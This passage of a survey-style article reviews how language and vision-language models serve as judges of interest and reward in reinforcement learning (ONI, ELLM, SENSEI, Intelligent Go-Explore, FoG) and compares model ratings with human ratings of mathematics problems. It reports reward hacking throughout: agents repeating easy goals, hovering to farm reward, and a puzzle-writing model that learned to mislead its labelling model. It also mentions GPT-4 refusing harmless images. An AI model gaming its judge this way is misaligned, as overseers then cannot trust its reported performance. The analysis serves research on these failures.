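Motif needs a varied set of recordings before it can start. Zheng and colleagues point out that this requirement is awkward in the situations where an intrinsic reward is most useful. Klissarov and colleagues got varied recordings by training agents on the game's score, but many environments have no score. The judge's comparisons can also take days of GPU time, and they must finish before the final agent begins to learn.

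Zheng and colleagues built a system called ONI that does everything at once. While the agent plays, ONI sends some of its captions to Llama 3.1 8B on a separate machine. The answers update the reward, and the agent continues training without waiting for them. Zheng and colleagues compared three ways to turn the answers into a reward:

| Version | What the judge does | Reward for a caption |
|---|---|---|
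| Retrieval | Labels one caption as helpful or unhelpful | 1 if a stored label says helpful; 0 if unhelpful or not yet labelled |
| Classification | The same | 1 if a network trained on the labels predicts "helpful", otherwise 0 |
| Ranking | Chooses between two captions, as in Motif | A score from a network trained on the choices |

In all three, ONI divides the reward by the cube of the number of times the caption has appeared in the episode, as Motif does.

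The classification version matched Motif on the score task and on reaching the third and fourth levels, but did somewhat worse on the oracle task. When agents trained without any task reward, it beat Motif on three of four measures of progress. These results are averages over five runs. The oracle result is hard to interpret because Zheng and colleagues kept the original task despite knowing about the hallucination exploit, so some of the successes may not involve the real oracle.

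ONI's main advantage is that it needs no recordings and no score to collect them with. The agent runs a little slower, at about 26,000 steps per second with the classification version compared with 32,000 without any judge. ONI also needs another GPU for the language model, which still labels at most about 0.04% of the agent's observations. That seems to be enough, since quadrupling the number of GPUs for labelling made no significant difference. When Zheng and colleagues kept only one label in a hundred, the retrieval version got much worse, but the classification version held up because it can generalise to captions it has no label for.

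A yes-or-no label is also cruder than a preference, since it gives the same reward for a few gold pieces as for a rare treasure. In ONI's tests, ranking did no better than classification, but those tests covered only the beginning of the game, where messages are few and repetitive. Ranking was also more fragile than classification. It failed when the system stored each caption only once, probably because the judge then rarely received the blank message. That message appears so often that it is the most important one to score correctly.

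The most awkward result for the whole approach is that a baseline that never queries a language model came close to Motif and ONI on the standard tasks, and sometimes matched them. The baseline converts each word of a caption into a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning, then adds the lists together. It does the same for the sentence about killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs. The reward is larger when the two sums are more similar, and is again reduced for repeats. Without that reduction, the baseline failed completely on all three tasks tested.

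So on these tasks, one helpful sentence from a person and a rule against repetition account for much of the judged reward's success. As with OMNI's filter in Crafter, the language model's advantage over a simple measure of similarity appeared only on harder problems. Zheng and colleagues trained agents with two opposite instructions, one to collect gold and avoid killing monsters, the other to do the reverse. The word-matching reward produced nearly identical agents, because both instructions mention gold and monsters. ONI's agents followed each instruction. Word matching also needs hints in the prompt, while Motif did well without them.

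In both Motif and ONI, only the count reduces the reward for a repeated event. The retrieval and classification versions of ONI label each caption only once, and the ranking version, like Motif, has the judge compare captions without information about earlier events. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues tried to make the judge also account for repetition. They showed it two sequences of NetHack events instead of two single events, and changed the prompt to discourage repetition. The agent then did about as well as with the count.

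This worked only under two conditions. The judge had to compare sequences during training. Performance collapsed when it labelled a fixed set in advance, probably because the agent's behaviour kept changing. The reward also had to depend on what the agent had done earlier, not just on the latest observation. Both conditions make sense for judging novelty, since the same event can be new to one agent and familiar to another. They also make the system more complicated than Motif, whose reward network needs only a single line of text.

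## Reward from suggested goals, images and remembered states

Motif and ONI rely on NetHack's text descriptions of events, and their foundation model judges events only after they happen. ELLM instead uses the model to suggest goals in advance, SENSEI to compare images, Intelligent Go-Explore to choose which earlier states to return to, and FoG to recognise behaviour that people want to avoid.

### Rewarding suggested goals

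Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, introduced ELLM, which trains an agent without any task reward by repeating these steps:

1. A program describes the scene in text, including what the agent sees and carries.
2. A language model reads the description and a list of verbs the agent can use, then suggests goals such as "chop tree" or "attack cow".
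3. ELLM removes any goal the agent has already reached in this episode.
4. The agent acts, and another program writes a caption of what it did.
5. ELLM compares the caption with each remaining goal and rewards the agent if one of them is close enough.

The comparison uses embeddings. If *E*(*c*) is the embedding of the caption and *E*(*g*) that of a goal, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

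similarity(*c*, *g*) = *E*(*c*) · *E*(*g*) / (‖*E*(*c*)‖ ‖*E*(*g*)‖)

goal reward = the highest similarity to any suggested goal if it is above a threshold *T*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose *T* is 0.9 and the suggestions are "chop tree" and "attack cow". If the agent chops a tree, it gets the caption "chop tree", which has a similarity of 1 to the first suggestion, so the agent's reward is 1. If it drinks water instead, and the caption has similarities of 0.4 and 0.3 to the two suggestions, both below *T*, the reward is 0.

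Step 3 limits the reward for each goal to once per episode. When Du and colleagues removed this rule, the agent learned to repeat a few easy goals and explored little else. ELLM therefore needs a hand-written rule against repetition, as Motif does.

Du and colleagues want the goals to be "plausibly useful", meaning that they suit the current scene and are things people might sensibly want to do. Drinking water qualifies, but drinking a tree is impossible and walking into lava is undesirable. A pure novelty reward would still reward the agent the first time it walked into lava, because that reward depends only on what the agent has done before. Plausible usefulness depends on what people usually do with things like water and lava, so the model can suggest a goal before the agent has any experience of it. Usefulness also differs from interest, since drinking water is useful but rather dull.

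### ELLM in Crafter and Housekeep

Crafter normally has a single "do" action that eats a plant or attacks a zombie, depending on what the agent is facing, so the agent can't try nonsensical actions. Du and colleagues replaced it with combinations of verbs and nouns, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and included many pointless ones, such as drinking a furnace. They also made the game a little easier, though the methods ranked the same without that change.

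Crafter has 22 achievements in a hierarchy that *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as up to eight levels deep. ELLM's agents unlocked about six per episode, while agents trained on novelty alone averaged fewer than three. Agents rewarded by an oracle for every sensible goal reached nine.

One of the novelty baselines helps explain the difference. It rewarded any verb-noun combination once per episode, provided the agent tried it on the right object, so drinking a tree counted if the agent was facing one. The oracle also rewarded each goal only once per episode, but it rewarded only sensible goals. The gap between their results therefore shows how much it helps to know which goals are sensible, and ELLM achieved a little over half of that improvement. The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary Crafter, where the "do"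 action already supplies much of this knowledge.

Later agents guided by language models score higher than ELLM's. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several that earn rewards of 12 to 13, with each achievement worth one point. But those agents learn from the game's own reward, which ELLM's agents never receive during this phase.

About 65% of the goals that ELLM's language model suggested were sensible and achievable, but roughly a third of the goals that earned reward made little sense, such as mining grass. The caption came from the action the agent chose, so an agent could earn reward by trying to mine grass while facing it, or by trying to mine stone without a pickaxe.

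The prompt's worked examples supplied much of the useful guidance. Six of the seven goals they named were among the ten sensible goals that the agent was rewarded for. When Du and colleagues tried a prompt with only two example goals, the agents did about as well, although the share of good suggestions fell to 34%. The longer list of examples therefore wasn't essential, but the new prompt also had nine written instructions, including one to use knowledge of Minecraft.

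The model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs before it can mine stone. ELLM gives no reward for goals the model doesn't suggest, so the agent could discover this step only by chance.

Du and colleagues then tested whether the agents' experience helped with seven specific tasks, such as making a wooden sword. Continuing to train the same network worked poorly because it quickly forgot useful behaviour. It worked better to train a new agent that took half of its exploratory actions from the old one. ELLM was the only method that had some success on every task, but results varied a lot between runs.

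In Housekeep, a simulated robot has to put away five misplaced objects in a room. The language model answered yes-or-no questions about whether each object belonged in each place, and the robot earned reward for following the answers. The correct places came from a survey of people. Before any training on the real task, ELLM's robots put more objects away correctly than the baselines did in three of four rooms.

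The robots did much better in the rooms where the model identified more of the correct places. It identified 86% and 88% of them in the first two rooms, compared with 50% and 67% in the others. Some of its "errors" were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table, so part of the disagreement was about taste.

### False matches

ELLM's main experiments used captions taken directly from the simulator, but a robot in a real house would need another model to write them. Du and colleagues tested such a model in Crafter, training it on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. They lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5 because people's wording was more varied.

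The new captions caused two kinds of mistake. People described chopping grass by its result, collecting a sapling, so the agent never earned the reward for the goal "chop grass" when it chopped grass. Chopping a tree often earned the reward for chopping grass as well, because the descriptions were similar. Performance fell but remained fairly good, perhaps because many of the false rewards went to actions that were worth learning anyway.

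*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found a more harmful version of the problem in agents rewarded by vision-language models. An agent can take a path that doesn't follow its instruction but has an embedding close to the instruction's. Rewarding such paths hindered learning.

Asking a model directly whether the agent succeeded removes the need to compare embeddings, but it can still produce false positives. In *VLAW* (2026), a recent vision-language model answered yes too often when asked whether a robot in a video had succeeded. Accepting a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 made the labels more reliable, at least on the 40 attempts checked by hand. A stricter threshold also risks rejecting real successes.

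### Comparing images for interest

*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to caption events. It first collects images from an agent that explores without a task. GPT-4 picks the more interesting image from each pair, and a network learns from these choices to score images, just as Motif's network learns to score messages.

The agent then learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of its actions. This model also learns to predict the interest score, so the agent can evaluate imagined situations as well as real ones. Eight other networks predict the world model's next internal state, and the variance of their predictions measures uncertainty. Their predictions differ for situations the agent hasn't experienced and converge as it learns.

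SENSEI combines the two measures:

exploration reward = *α* × predicted interest + *β* × uncertainty

In KeyRoom, a task where the agent needs a key to reach the exit, the weight on interest, *α*, is normally 1 and the weight on uncertainty, *β*, is 0.1. When the predicted interest is in the top tenth of recent values, *α* falls to 0.3 and *β* rises to 1, so uncertainty counts about 33 times as much relative to interest. The agent first looks for something interesting, such as a key, and then tries things whose results it can't yet predict.

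Another task, KeyChest, shows why rewarding interestingness alone isn't enough. The agent has to find a key and use it to open a chest, and GPT-4 rates standing beside the chest with the key as interesting. Opening the chest ends the episode and stops the rewards, so an agent that arrives at step 200 of an 800-step episode can collect up to 600 more rewards by waiting. When Sancaktar and colleagues removed the uncertainty term, the agent hovered around the chest in this way. The uncertainty term gives it a reason to find out what opening the chest does.

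In Robodesk, a simulation of a robot arm at a desk, an agent driven only by uncertainty mostly stretched its arm, while one driven only by interest kept returning to the buttons, the drawer and one block, all near its starting position. Averaged over three runs per agent, SENSEI's agent touched and moved most objects more often than either the uncertainty-driven agent or one trained with random network distillation.

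Sancaktar and colleagues also tried six fixed combinations of weights in Robodesk. None worked as consistently as switching between weights, and too much weight on interest again confined the agent to a few objects.

In KeyRoom and KeyChest, SENSEI's agents completed the tasks more often while exploring than agents driven by uncertainty, across ten runs each. Their world models also helped new agents learn the tasks faster. In KeyRoom, a standard method without a world model needed more than 20 million steps to succeed consistently, and Sancaktar and colleagues put SENSEI's advantage at roughly a hundredfold. That implies about 200,000 steps for SENSEI, which must exclude the 500,000 steps of exploration and the 500,000 steps used to collect images. Including them makes the advantage closer to twentyfold.

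### How much did GPT-4 decide?

The Robodesk prompt instructed GPT-4 to treat some behaviors as interesting, such as a robot holding an object, pushing a button or stacking blocks, and to treat stretching the arm without touching anything as uninteresting. The prompt's success alone is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 has a suitable sense of what is interesting.

In a second version, GPT-4 received an image of the desk, described it and suggested what would be useful and interesting for the agent to explore. It then compared images using its own answer. The resulting agent interacted with objects about as often as in the first version, so GPT-4 could evidently supply a suitable standard for the comparisons itself.

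People still had some influence. Before GPT-4 saw the Robodesk image pairs, Sancaktar and colleagues selected them using a hand-written oracle of interest, so that many pairs would contrast interesting and uninteresting behaviour. They expect that more random pairs would make this step unnecessary, but they didn't test that. The second version appears to have used the same pairs.

GPT-4's judgments were also noisy. Its judgments from two camera angles agreed on only about 70% of the pairs, and the system discarded the rest. Agents trained on the oracle's judgments interacted with objects more often than agents trained on GPT-4's. The initial images also mattered, because the reward network could only learn from the judge about behaviour that appeared in them. When the images mostly showed an arm bumping into a cabinet and a block, the oracle-trained agent concentrated on those objects.

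GPT-4 sometimes refused to compare images from MiniHack, the NetHack-based software behind the two key tasks. Sancaktar and colleagues suspected that it misclassified the character's horned helmet as satanic imagery, so they redrew the character as a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt.

### Returning to promising states

An exploring agent can find a promising place and then fail to get back to it. Go-Explore, an earlier family of algorithms, addresses this by saving states in an archive, restoring one and exploring from there. People have to write the rules for which states to save and revisit. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the rules depended on whether the agent had reached a new location or had more keys than before.

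*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) replaced these rules with GPT-4, which chooses the most promising state in the archive, picks several actions to try from there, and decides whether each new state is "interestingly new" enough to save. The prompt defines "interestingly new" as relevant to the task or potentially leading to further discoveries. GPT-4 also receives a record of the actions it has already tried from each state.

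The system produces a sequence of actions that solves a given problem, so its notion of interest is more closely tied to a goal than SENSEI's. It does not train a policy or assign rewards.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of problem. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Using GPT-4, the system solved all 100 test problems within 150 operations each. On average, it found a solution 70.8% faster than depth-first search, which follows one line of possibilities to its end before trying another. In BabyAI, it did best or nearly best on each of five types of instruction, with only 250 steps per problem. It also worked with images in place of text. In TextWorld, it did better than the other language-model agents on all three text adventures tested.

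Intelligent Go-Explore was the only method to find the coin in Coin Collector, a maze of 40 rooms. The shortest route took 20 steps and the limit was 25, so an agent that had to start from the beginning could make only a couple of wrong turns. Intelligent Go-Explore could restore an earlier room and try another exit. Some of its success may therefore come from being able to return to saved states, regardless of how well GPT-4 chose them.

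Lu and colleagues measured how much each judgment contributed by replacing it with a simple rule. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in the Game of 24, in BabyAI tasks that require putting one object next to another, and in a TextWorld cooking game.

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| Random actions | 68 | 24 | 0 |
| Random choice of saved state | 96 | 48 | 76 |
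| Every new state saved | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| No record of actions tried from each state | 33 | 72 | 72 |
| Random actions and states, with every state saved | 61 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing good actions mattered most in BabyAI and the cooking game. In the Game of 24, a simple record of what GPT-4 had already tried mattered more than any of its judgments. Deciding which states to revisit and save seemed to help in the two longer tasks, but those results come from only 25 runs and have wide margins of error. GPT-4's selections also kept the archive small, at about 26 states on average in BabyAI, compared with 204 when the system saved everything.

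The comparison with hand-written rules is less convincing. Lu and colleagues tested a version of Go-Explore that used random actions and a general rule favouring rarely visited states. It solved 38% of the Game of 24 problems, 4% in BabyAI and none in the cooking game. But the original algorithm used rules designed for each game and ran for millions of steps or more. The experiment shows that GPT-4 is much better than a generic rule on a small budget, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 would beat rules written by an expert.

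### Keeping skills within limits

Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, don't ask the model what is interesting at all. Their system, FoG, builds on a method called METRA, which teaches a robot varied ways of moving without a task. METRA learns a map *φ* that turns each state into a point in an abstract space. Each skill *z* is a direction in that space, and the robot earns reward for moving along it. FoG multiplies this reward by a score for the state *s*′ that the robot reaches from state *s*:

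skill reward = (*φ*(*s*′) − *φ*(*s*)) · *z*

FoG reward = *f*(*s*′) × skill reward

The score *f* is 1 if the new state is acceptable and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, if it isn't. This *α* is unrelated to the weight in SENSEI. With *α* = 0, a movement that would earn 0.5 keeps that reward if the robot is upright, but earns nothing if it has flipped over.

METRA's simulated cheetah often learns to flip or roll because that is another way to travel. This could damage a real robot. Yang and colleagues gave ChatGPT a description of the robot's state variables and asked it to write a program that detects flipping. The program checked whether the cheetah's body had tilted more than 90 degrees. With this score, the cheetah learned not to roll over, whereas METRA's cheetah rolled over more than half the time.

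For agents that see only images, FoG uses CLIP, a vision-language model that gives images and text comparable embeddings, to check whether each image is closer to "agent stands normally" or "agent flips over". The cheetah trained with METRA flipped in over 70% of test episodes. The cheetah trained with FoG flipped least of the seven methods tested and covered about as much ground as METRA's. Each result comes from three runs.

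People decide what is desirable here, the foundation model only recognises it, and METRA provides the variety. A judge asked for interesting behaviour might well rate a somersault above ordinary running, so asking it what is interesting instead of what is desirable could make the problem worse.

Multiplying the rewards also protects the agent from some errors in CLIP's scores. When Yang and colleagues used those scores as the only reward, the agent learned to hold a pose and barely moved. In FoG, the robot gets no reward for an acceptable pose unless it also moves in the direction of its skill.

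A strict filter can stop exploration, however. With *α* = 0, a four-legged robot flipped in fewer than 20% of episodes but stayed near its starting point. Raising *α* to 0.1 eliminated the flips and let it travel much further. When Yang and colleagues used FoG to try to keep the cheetah both from flipping and from entering an area, it stopped flipping but still entered the area.

### Cost, captions and missing knowledge

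| System | Queries to the foundation model | Input | What the model has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLM | Goals for each new scene description | Text descriptions of scenes and actions | Which goals make sense in each scene |
| SENSEI | 100,000 to 200,000 image pairs, before the main training | Images, plus a text inventory in MiniHack | What interesting behaviour looks like |
| Intelligent Go-Explore | Every action, and which states to save and revisit | Text or images | What is likely to lead to a solution |
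| FoG | One program, or image comparisons throughout training | Named state variables or images | Whether a state fits a description |

ELLM can be expensive because it needs suggestions throughout training. Du and colleagues estimate that querying the language model every time would take 27 hours and cost thousands of dollars over a run of five million steps. They avoided most of that time and expense by storing answers and reusing them for identical descriptions, but this works less well when scenes rarely repeat.

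Most of SENSEI's cost comes before the agent trains. Comparing 200,000 pairs with GPT-4o costs about $400, at $0.002 per pair, and the agent can then train for as long as necessary without another query. Intelligent Go-Explore, by contrast, must query GPT-4 again for every new problem. FoG costs least when a single program can compute the score. With images, FoG takes about 1.5 times as long to run as METRA.

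A judge that works without captions can still lack information it needs. SENSEI's judgments get worse when the robot arm hides an object, so Sancaktar and colleagues used a second camera. FoG's image-based version had no direct information about position, so Yang and colleagues described forbidden areas by the colour of the floor.

The systems also differ in how well they recover from gaps in the judge's knowledge. ELLM gives no reward for a useful goal that the model never suggests. In Intelligent Go-Explore, GPT-4 may discard a valuable state, but the agent can still find it again by another route. SENSEI's agent can earn a reward for uncertainty even in states that GPT-4 judges uninteresting, as long as the designers give that reward some weight in those states. In Robodesk, they set that weight to zero. Du and colleagues suggest adding a novelty reward to ELLM to compensate for gaps in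 the model's suggestions, which would give its agent some chance of discovering the pickaxe.

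## How well model judgments match what people find interesting

Systems that use a foundation model to judge what is interesting share OMNI's premise that a model trained on people's writing has learned what they find interesting. This premise combines the claims that the model can predict how people would rate a task, that its choices help an agent learn, and that those choices stay good over a long run, after the agent has run out of obvious tasks. Some of these claims could be true while others are false.

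Most of the evidence is about how well agents learn, not how closely model judgments match people's. In Crafter, OMNI's agents learned 14 of the 15 tasks that Zhang and colleagues considered interesting, compared with 9 for learning progress alone and 3 for uniform sampling. This doesn't show that GPT-3's judgments match people's, since sentence embeddings worked as well on the repetitive tasks. A model that predicted people's ratings perfectly could also choose poor training tasks, since a task may interest people and still be far too hard for the agent.

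The human surveys in OMNI-EPIC and Automated Capability Discovery don't establish how well model judgments match what people find interesting either. The 50 people in the OMNI-EPIC survey judged whether the robot had succeeded, not whether its task was worth attempting. For Automated Capability Discovery, Lu and colleagues asked people whether each task made sense, how hard it was and whether GPT-4o had solved it. A dull task could do well on all three questions. The survey also asked whether GPT-4o's success or failure was surprising, which is closer to interest, but the main results cover only the other questions.

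In one informal comparison, Lu and colleagues judged their own hand-picked highlights better than those GPT-4o chose for a report on its own results. They had prompted it to pick out successes and failures that would surprise an expert. One of its picks was its correct description of the creases left by folding a square of paper in four directions. They suggest improving the automatic selection in future work.

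### Rating the same mathematics problems

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) tests this much more directly. The researchers compared the ratings of twelve language models with those of 63 people with college-level experience of mathematics, recruited through a crowdsourcing site. They used 18 problems, including "What is 28 + 13?" as a control. The problems came from American school competitions, along with handwritten variants that had larger numbers, more steps or more ambiguous wording. Each person thought about each of ten problems for at least a minute, then rated how interesting and difficult it was from 0 to 100.

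The models' average ratings agree fairly well with people's. They accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings (R²), depending on the model, and Mistral's models did best. When Mishra and colleagues randomly split the human raters into two groups, one group's averages accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other's.

The best models therefore seem to predict people better than people predict each other, but the comparison favors the models. They had to match the full group's average, which is less noisy than the half-group averages used to measure how well people predict each other. By the standard statistical correction, a model that knew the true averages would reach about 0.92, so even the best model has room to improve.

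With only 18 problems, a few extreme ones can also account for much of the agreement between model and human judgments. A model gets credit for easy guesses, such as that people will find 28 + 13 less interesting than a competition problem.

A larger gap between this study and open-ended learning is that each person saw either a problem or its variant, never both, so the ratings measure how interesting a problem is on its own. OMNI's judge has to decide whether a task is still interesting *given what the agent can already do*. A person might enjoy either version of a problem but not the second one straight after the first. A model could therefore match these ratings closely and still judge redundancy badly, or match them poorly and judge redundancy well.

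### The spread of opinion

People disagree about what is interesting, and averaging their ratings hides the disagreement. Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and a model rates it 50 three times. Both averages are 50. To compare the full sets of ratings, Mishra and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance. For sets of equal size, this means sorting both sets, pairing the ratings in order and averaging the differences. In this example, the distance is (30 + 0 + 30) / 3 = 20 points.

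The table gives this distance for people and for six of the models. For people, it is the distance between random halves of the group. The last column shows how closely each rater's judgments of interest follow their judgments of difficulty.

| Rater | Distance from people's ratings | R² between interest and difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.5 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 0.87 |
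| DeepSeek R1 | 16.4 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21.1 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 0.86 |
| o3 | 21.9 | 0.96 |

Only Mistral 7B, a small model, comes close to the human spread, and this depends on the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The table uses a temperature of 1.0. At 0.3, Mistral 7B's distance rises to 19.0, about the same as the other models'. Much of its apparent diversity of taste is therefore probably random variation in one model's answers rather than the kind of difference in taste found among people.

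Two tasks can have the same average rating of 50 even if everyone rates the first one 50, while half of people love the second and the other half find it worthless. The second task might well be the better choice in a search for new ideas, but a model that rates both 50 can't pick it out. A system that only needs to classify tasks as interesting or boring could perhaps ignore this spread in ratings.

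### Difficulty and elegance

Models' ratings of interest also track their ratings of difficulty more closely than people's do. The R² between the two ratings was above 0.8 for ten of the twelve models, while for individual people it averaged 0.47 and varied a lot. This difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because the models' figures appear to use averages over repeated answers, which removes noise that would lower the R².

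If a judge treats hard tasks as interesting, the training tasks it chooses will gradually become too hard for the agent unless something else limits their difficulty. OMNI-EPIC failed in its one run without a request for learnable tasks, which is consistent with this. OMNI limits difficulty by multiplying the judge's verdict by learning progress.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the length of a model's reasoning could serve as a proxy for interest. Four reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, wrote more about the school-competition problems they later rated as interesting. But they also wrote more about problems they rated as difficult, so length may only reflect difficulty. The link between length and interest disappeared for harder problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

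Olympiad contestants gave rather different reasons for finding a problem interesting. Mishra and colleagues surveyed 48 of them at the 2024 competition. The reasons contestants ticked most often were a simple and elegant problem statement, a solution that needed no sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution.

The contestants also rated how important various criteria are in general, from "not important" to "very important". Their answers to each question covered the whole scale. When asked the same question 50 times, most models gave only one or two different answers. Only the 7B and 24B Mistral models reflected the range of human answers well.

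A fair objection is that a single contestant asked the same question 50 times would be just as repetitive, which weakens the conclusion that models misunderstand people's reasons. The repetitiveness is still a problem for a learning system, though, because such a system usually relies on one model to answer thousands of questions, and those answers reflect one set of priorities.

### Problems that models write

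In OMNI-EPIC and Automated Capability Discovery, the judge assesses tasks written by another model or by itself. Mishra and colleagues also tested this case. They asked Mistral 7B, Qwen 235B Thinking and o3 for interesting competition problems, and the models wrote 90 in total. The researchers removed invalid problems by hand, and 30 new participants rated two batches of the rest without knowing that models had written them.

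People found many of these problems reasonably interesting. Average ratings were 59 for the problems Mistral 7B wrote, 62 for o3's and 63 for Qwen's, with no significant difference. Mistral 7B's judgments matched people's ratings most closely, but that apparently didn't make it better at writing interesting problems.

The models were much worse at predicting which of the new problems people would like. The best, GPT-OSS-120B, had a correlation of 0.336 with people's ratings (an R² of 0.11, compared with up to 0.78 on the original problems). The models that had agreed most with people on the original problems did no better than the others on the new ones, and perhaps slightly worse.

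With only about twenty problems, a correlation of 0.336 is weak evidence, compatible with anything from no agreement to fairly strong agreement. The new problems may also have been more alike in quality, which would make any ranking harder to predict. Still, this is the closest available test of what a self-generating curriculum requires, and it gives little reason to assume that a judge that agrees with people on human-written tasks will also agree with them on generated ones.

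The human ratings are also an imperfect standard. One of Mistral 7B's problems defines two numbers, *d* and *i*, through two pairs of equations, and the task is to find the remainder when *d* is divided by *i*. As printed, the equations give *d* = 11.4, so there is no ordinary whole-number remainder. The problem passed the manual check, and people rated it 75.3, the second-highest in its batch.

In the other batch, Qwen wrote a problem about a sequence that starts at 1, in which each new term is the smallest unused number that makes a perfect square when added to the term before. This complicated rule produces a well-known pattern, the triangular numbers (1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on). The problem got 53.3, the third-lowest rating in its batch. Different people rated the two batches, and each figure could be off by about 14 points, so the order isn't certain. But raters who hadn't solved the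 problems could easily have missed both the flaw and the pattern.

### Whose interest does the model have?

An Olympiad contestant who values elegance might well have reversed those two ratings. Zhang and colleagues describe OMNI's judge as suggesting what humans would typically find interesting to learn next, but "humans" includes the contestant, the crowd worker and many people who would not want to do either problem. A model's answer could reflect the people who wrote its pretraining text, the people whose preferences shaped its later fine-tuning, or the person who wrote the prompt.

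OMNI assumes that models learn what people find interesting from the human-written text used in pretraining. The mathematics study can't isolate the effect of that text, because all twelve models had been trained further after pretraining. A cleaner test would have the same model rate the same problems before and after fine-tuning. If its ratings matched people's just as well before fine-tuning, the agreement could be attributed to pretraining.

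Fine-tuning seems to affect what a model proposes. Lu and colleagues ran Automated Capability Discovery on GPT-4o twice, with GPT-4o inventing the tasks the first time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 the second. Sonnet's tasks covered many of the same subjects but also included stranger ones, such as biology inspired by quantum physics and a language for creatures that communicate by echolocation. Lu and colleagues think this is probably because Anthropic trained Sonnet to have a more creative personality. They didn't test this explanation, and the two models differ in many other ways.

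The influence of the prompt's author is the best documented, because researchers have changed prompts while keeping the model the same. In LMA3, for example, more elaborate examples in the prompt made the goals more varied. OMNI also defined what counted as a correct judgment, by labeling as interesting the 15 of Crafter's 22 tasks that had nothing to do with survival. GPT-3 nearly matched the oracle based on these labels, which shows agreement with a few researchers about one game, not with people in general.

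### When different models choose alike

One remedy for a narrow judge is to use several, but this helps less when the judges are similar, and models from the same family tend to be very similar. The average correlation between interest ratings within a family was 0.95 for OpenAI's models, 0.90 for both Qwen's and Mistral's, and 0.65 for the two Llama 4 models.

Agreement between models is a problem when it comes from shared errors, since two perfect judges would also agree completely. Mishra and colleagues pooled the ratings from every combination of two or more of their twelve models and measured each pool's distance from people's ratings. Pooling GPT-5 with o3 gave a distance of 20.6, hardly better than either alone. Pooling o3 with Mistral 7B and Qwen 235B Instruct gave 9.3, about as close as two random groups of people are to each other. The best pool had four models, and adding more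 usually made the match worse.

Mishra and colleagues attribute this to similarity within model families, and cite *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how alike language models' open-ended outputs are. The Mishra group's result for pools also held on problems they hadn't used to choose the models. But combining models that each give a narrow range of ratings, but around different values, produces a wide range, so the result doesn't show that a pool captures why people differ.

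What models write also shows signs of convergence. Mishra and colleagues mapped 360 problems from all twelve models by text similarity, and the problems mostly fell in different regions from those written by people. Every model received the same request, which may partly explain the separation, and two-dimensional maps of this kind can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

Automated Capability Discovery gives mixed evidence. Repeated runs with different random seeds produced similar collections of tasks. Lu and colleagues regard this as a strength because it gives each model a stable "signature" of what it can do. But it is a weakness in a system meant to keep finding new things, because rerunning the search mostly repeats earlier findings.

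Changing the model helped more, with Sonnet's run keeping 2,873 new task families and GPT-4o's keeping 1,330 in the same number of rounds. But each model both proposes the tasks and judges which are new enough to keep, so Sonnet may have kept more because it judged more leniently. It accepted 57% of its own proposals, compared with GPT-4o's 27%.

Shared blind spots would harm a long search. Suppose each of three judges wrongly rejects a promising kind of task 20% of the time, and the system keeps any task that at least one of them accepts. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject it only 0.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure is still 20%, so three judges do no better than one. The loss can also compound, because only tasks accepted into the archive serve as examples for later proposals.

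Faldor and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that a model shown a growing archive of discoveries could propose and judge tasks well outside its training data, because the archive keeps giving it new discoveries to build on. They couldn't find OMNI-EPIC's environments online, but they don't rule out that similar ones were in the training data. They leave the larger claim, that a model could go well beyond its training data, to future work.

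The longest runs are somewhat encouraging, since neither OMNI-EPIC nor Automated Capability Discovery had run out of new tasks by the end. But in both systems a model judged what counted as new. Nobody asked people whether the tasks from the last rounds were as interesting as the early ones, which would be fairly easy to check.

### What optimisation does to a judge

Even an inaccurate judge can be useful when it only picks from a fixed set of tasks. Suppose it picks the task it scores highest out of 100, and both its scores and people's ratings follow bell curves. That task will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the judge's average. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.88 with people's ratings, as the best model's did on the original mathematics problems, people will on average rate the task 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. With the correlation of 0.336 found for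 model-written problems, they will rate it about 0.8 above, which is only a third of the apparent gain but still better than a random choice.

Fine-tuning the generator to raise the judge's scores is more dangerous, because it changes the pool of tasks to choose from. Motif's judge tended to favor longer messages. If a judge of task descriptions had the same bias and added one point for every ten words regardless of content, a generator could gain ten points by producing a better idea or by adding a hundred words of padding, and padding is much easier to learn. Once every description was padded, the scores would mostly reflect length, and their correlation with human interest would fall even though the judge hadn't changed.

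Zhang and colleagues expect something like this to happen with any model of interestingness once training optimises for its ratings. OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and Automated Capability Discovery can't confirm this, because none of them updates the generator's weights. A direct test would fine-tune a generator on a judge's ratings and have people rate samples of its tasks at intervals, to see when their ratings diverge from the judge's.

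The closest case is the puzzle-writing model in Dharna and colleagues' collection, which learned to mislead the model that labelled its puzzles, although those labels concerned skills rather than how interesting the puzzles were.

A generator could exploit other flaws in the judging besides length bias. If a judge rates tasks as interesting just because they are difficult, a generator could score well with tasks that nobody can do. If the automatic grader is too lenient, as in Automated Capability Discovery, a generator could be rewarded for tasks that only look solved.

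### Asking people again

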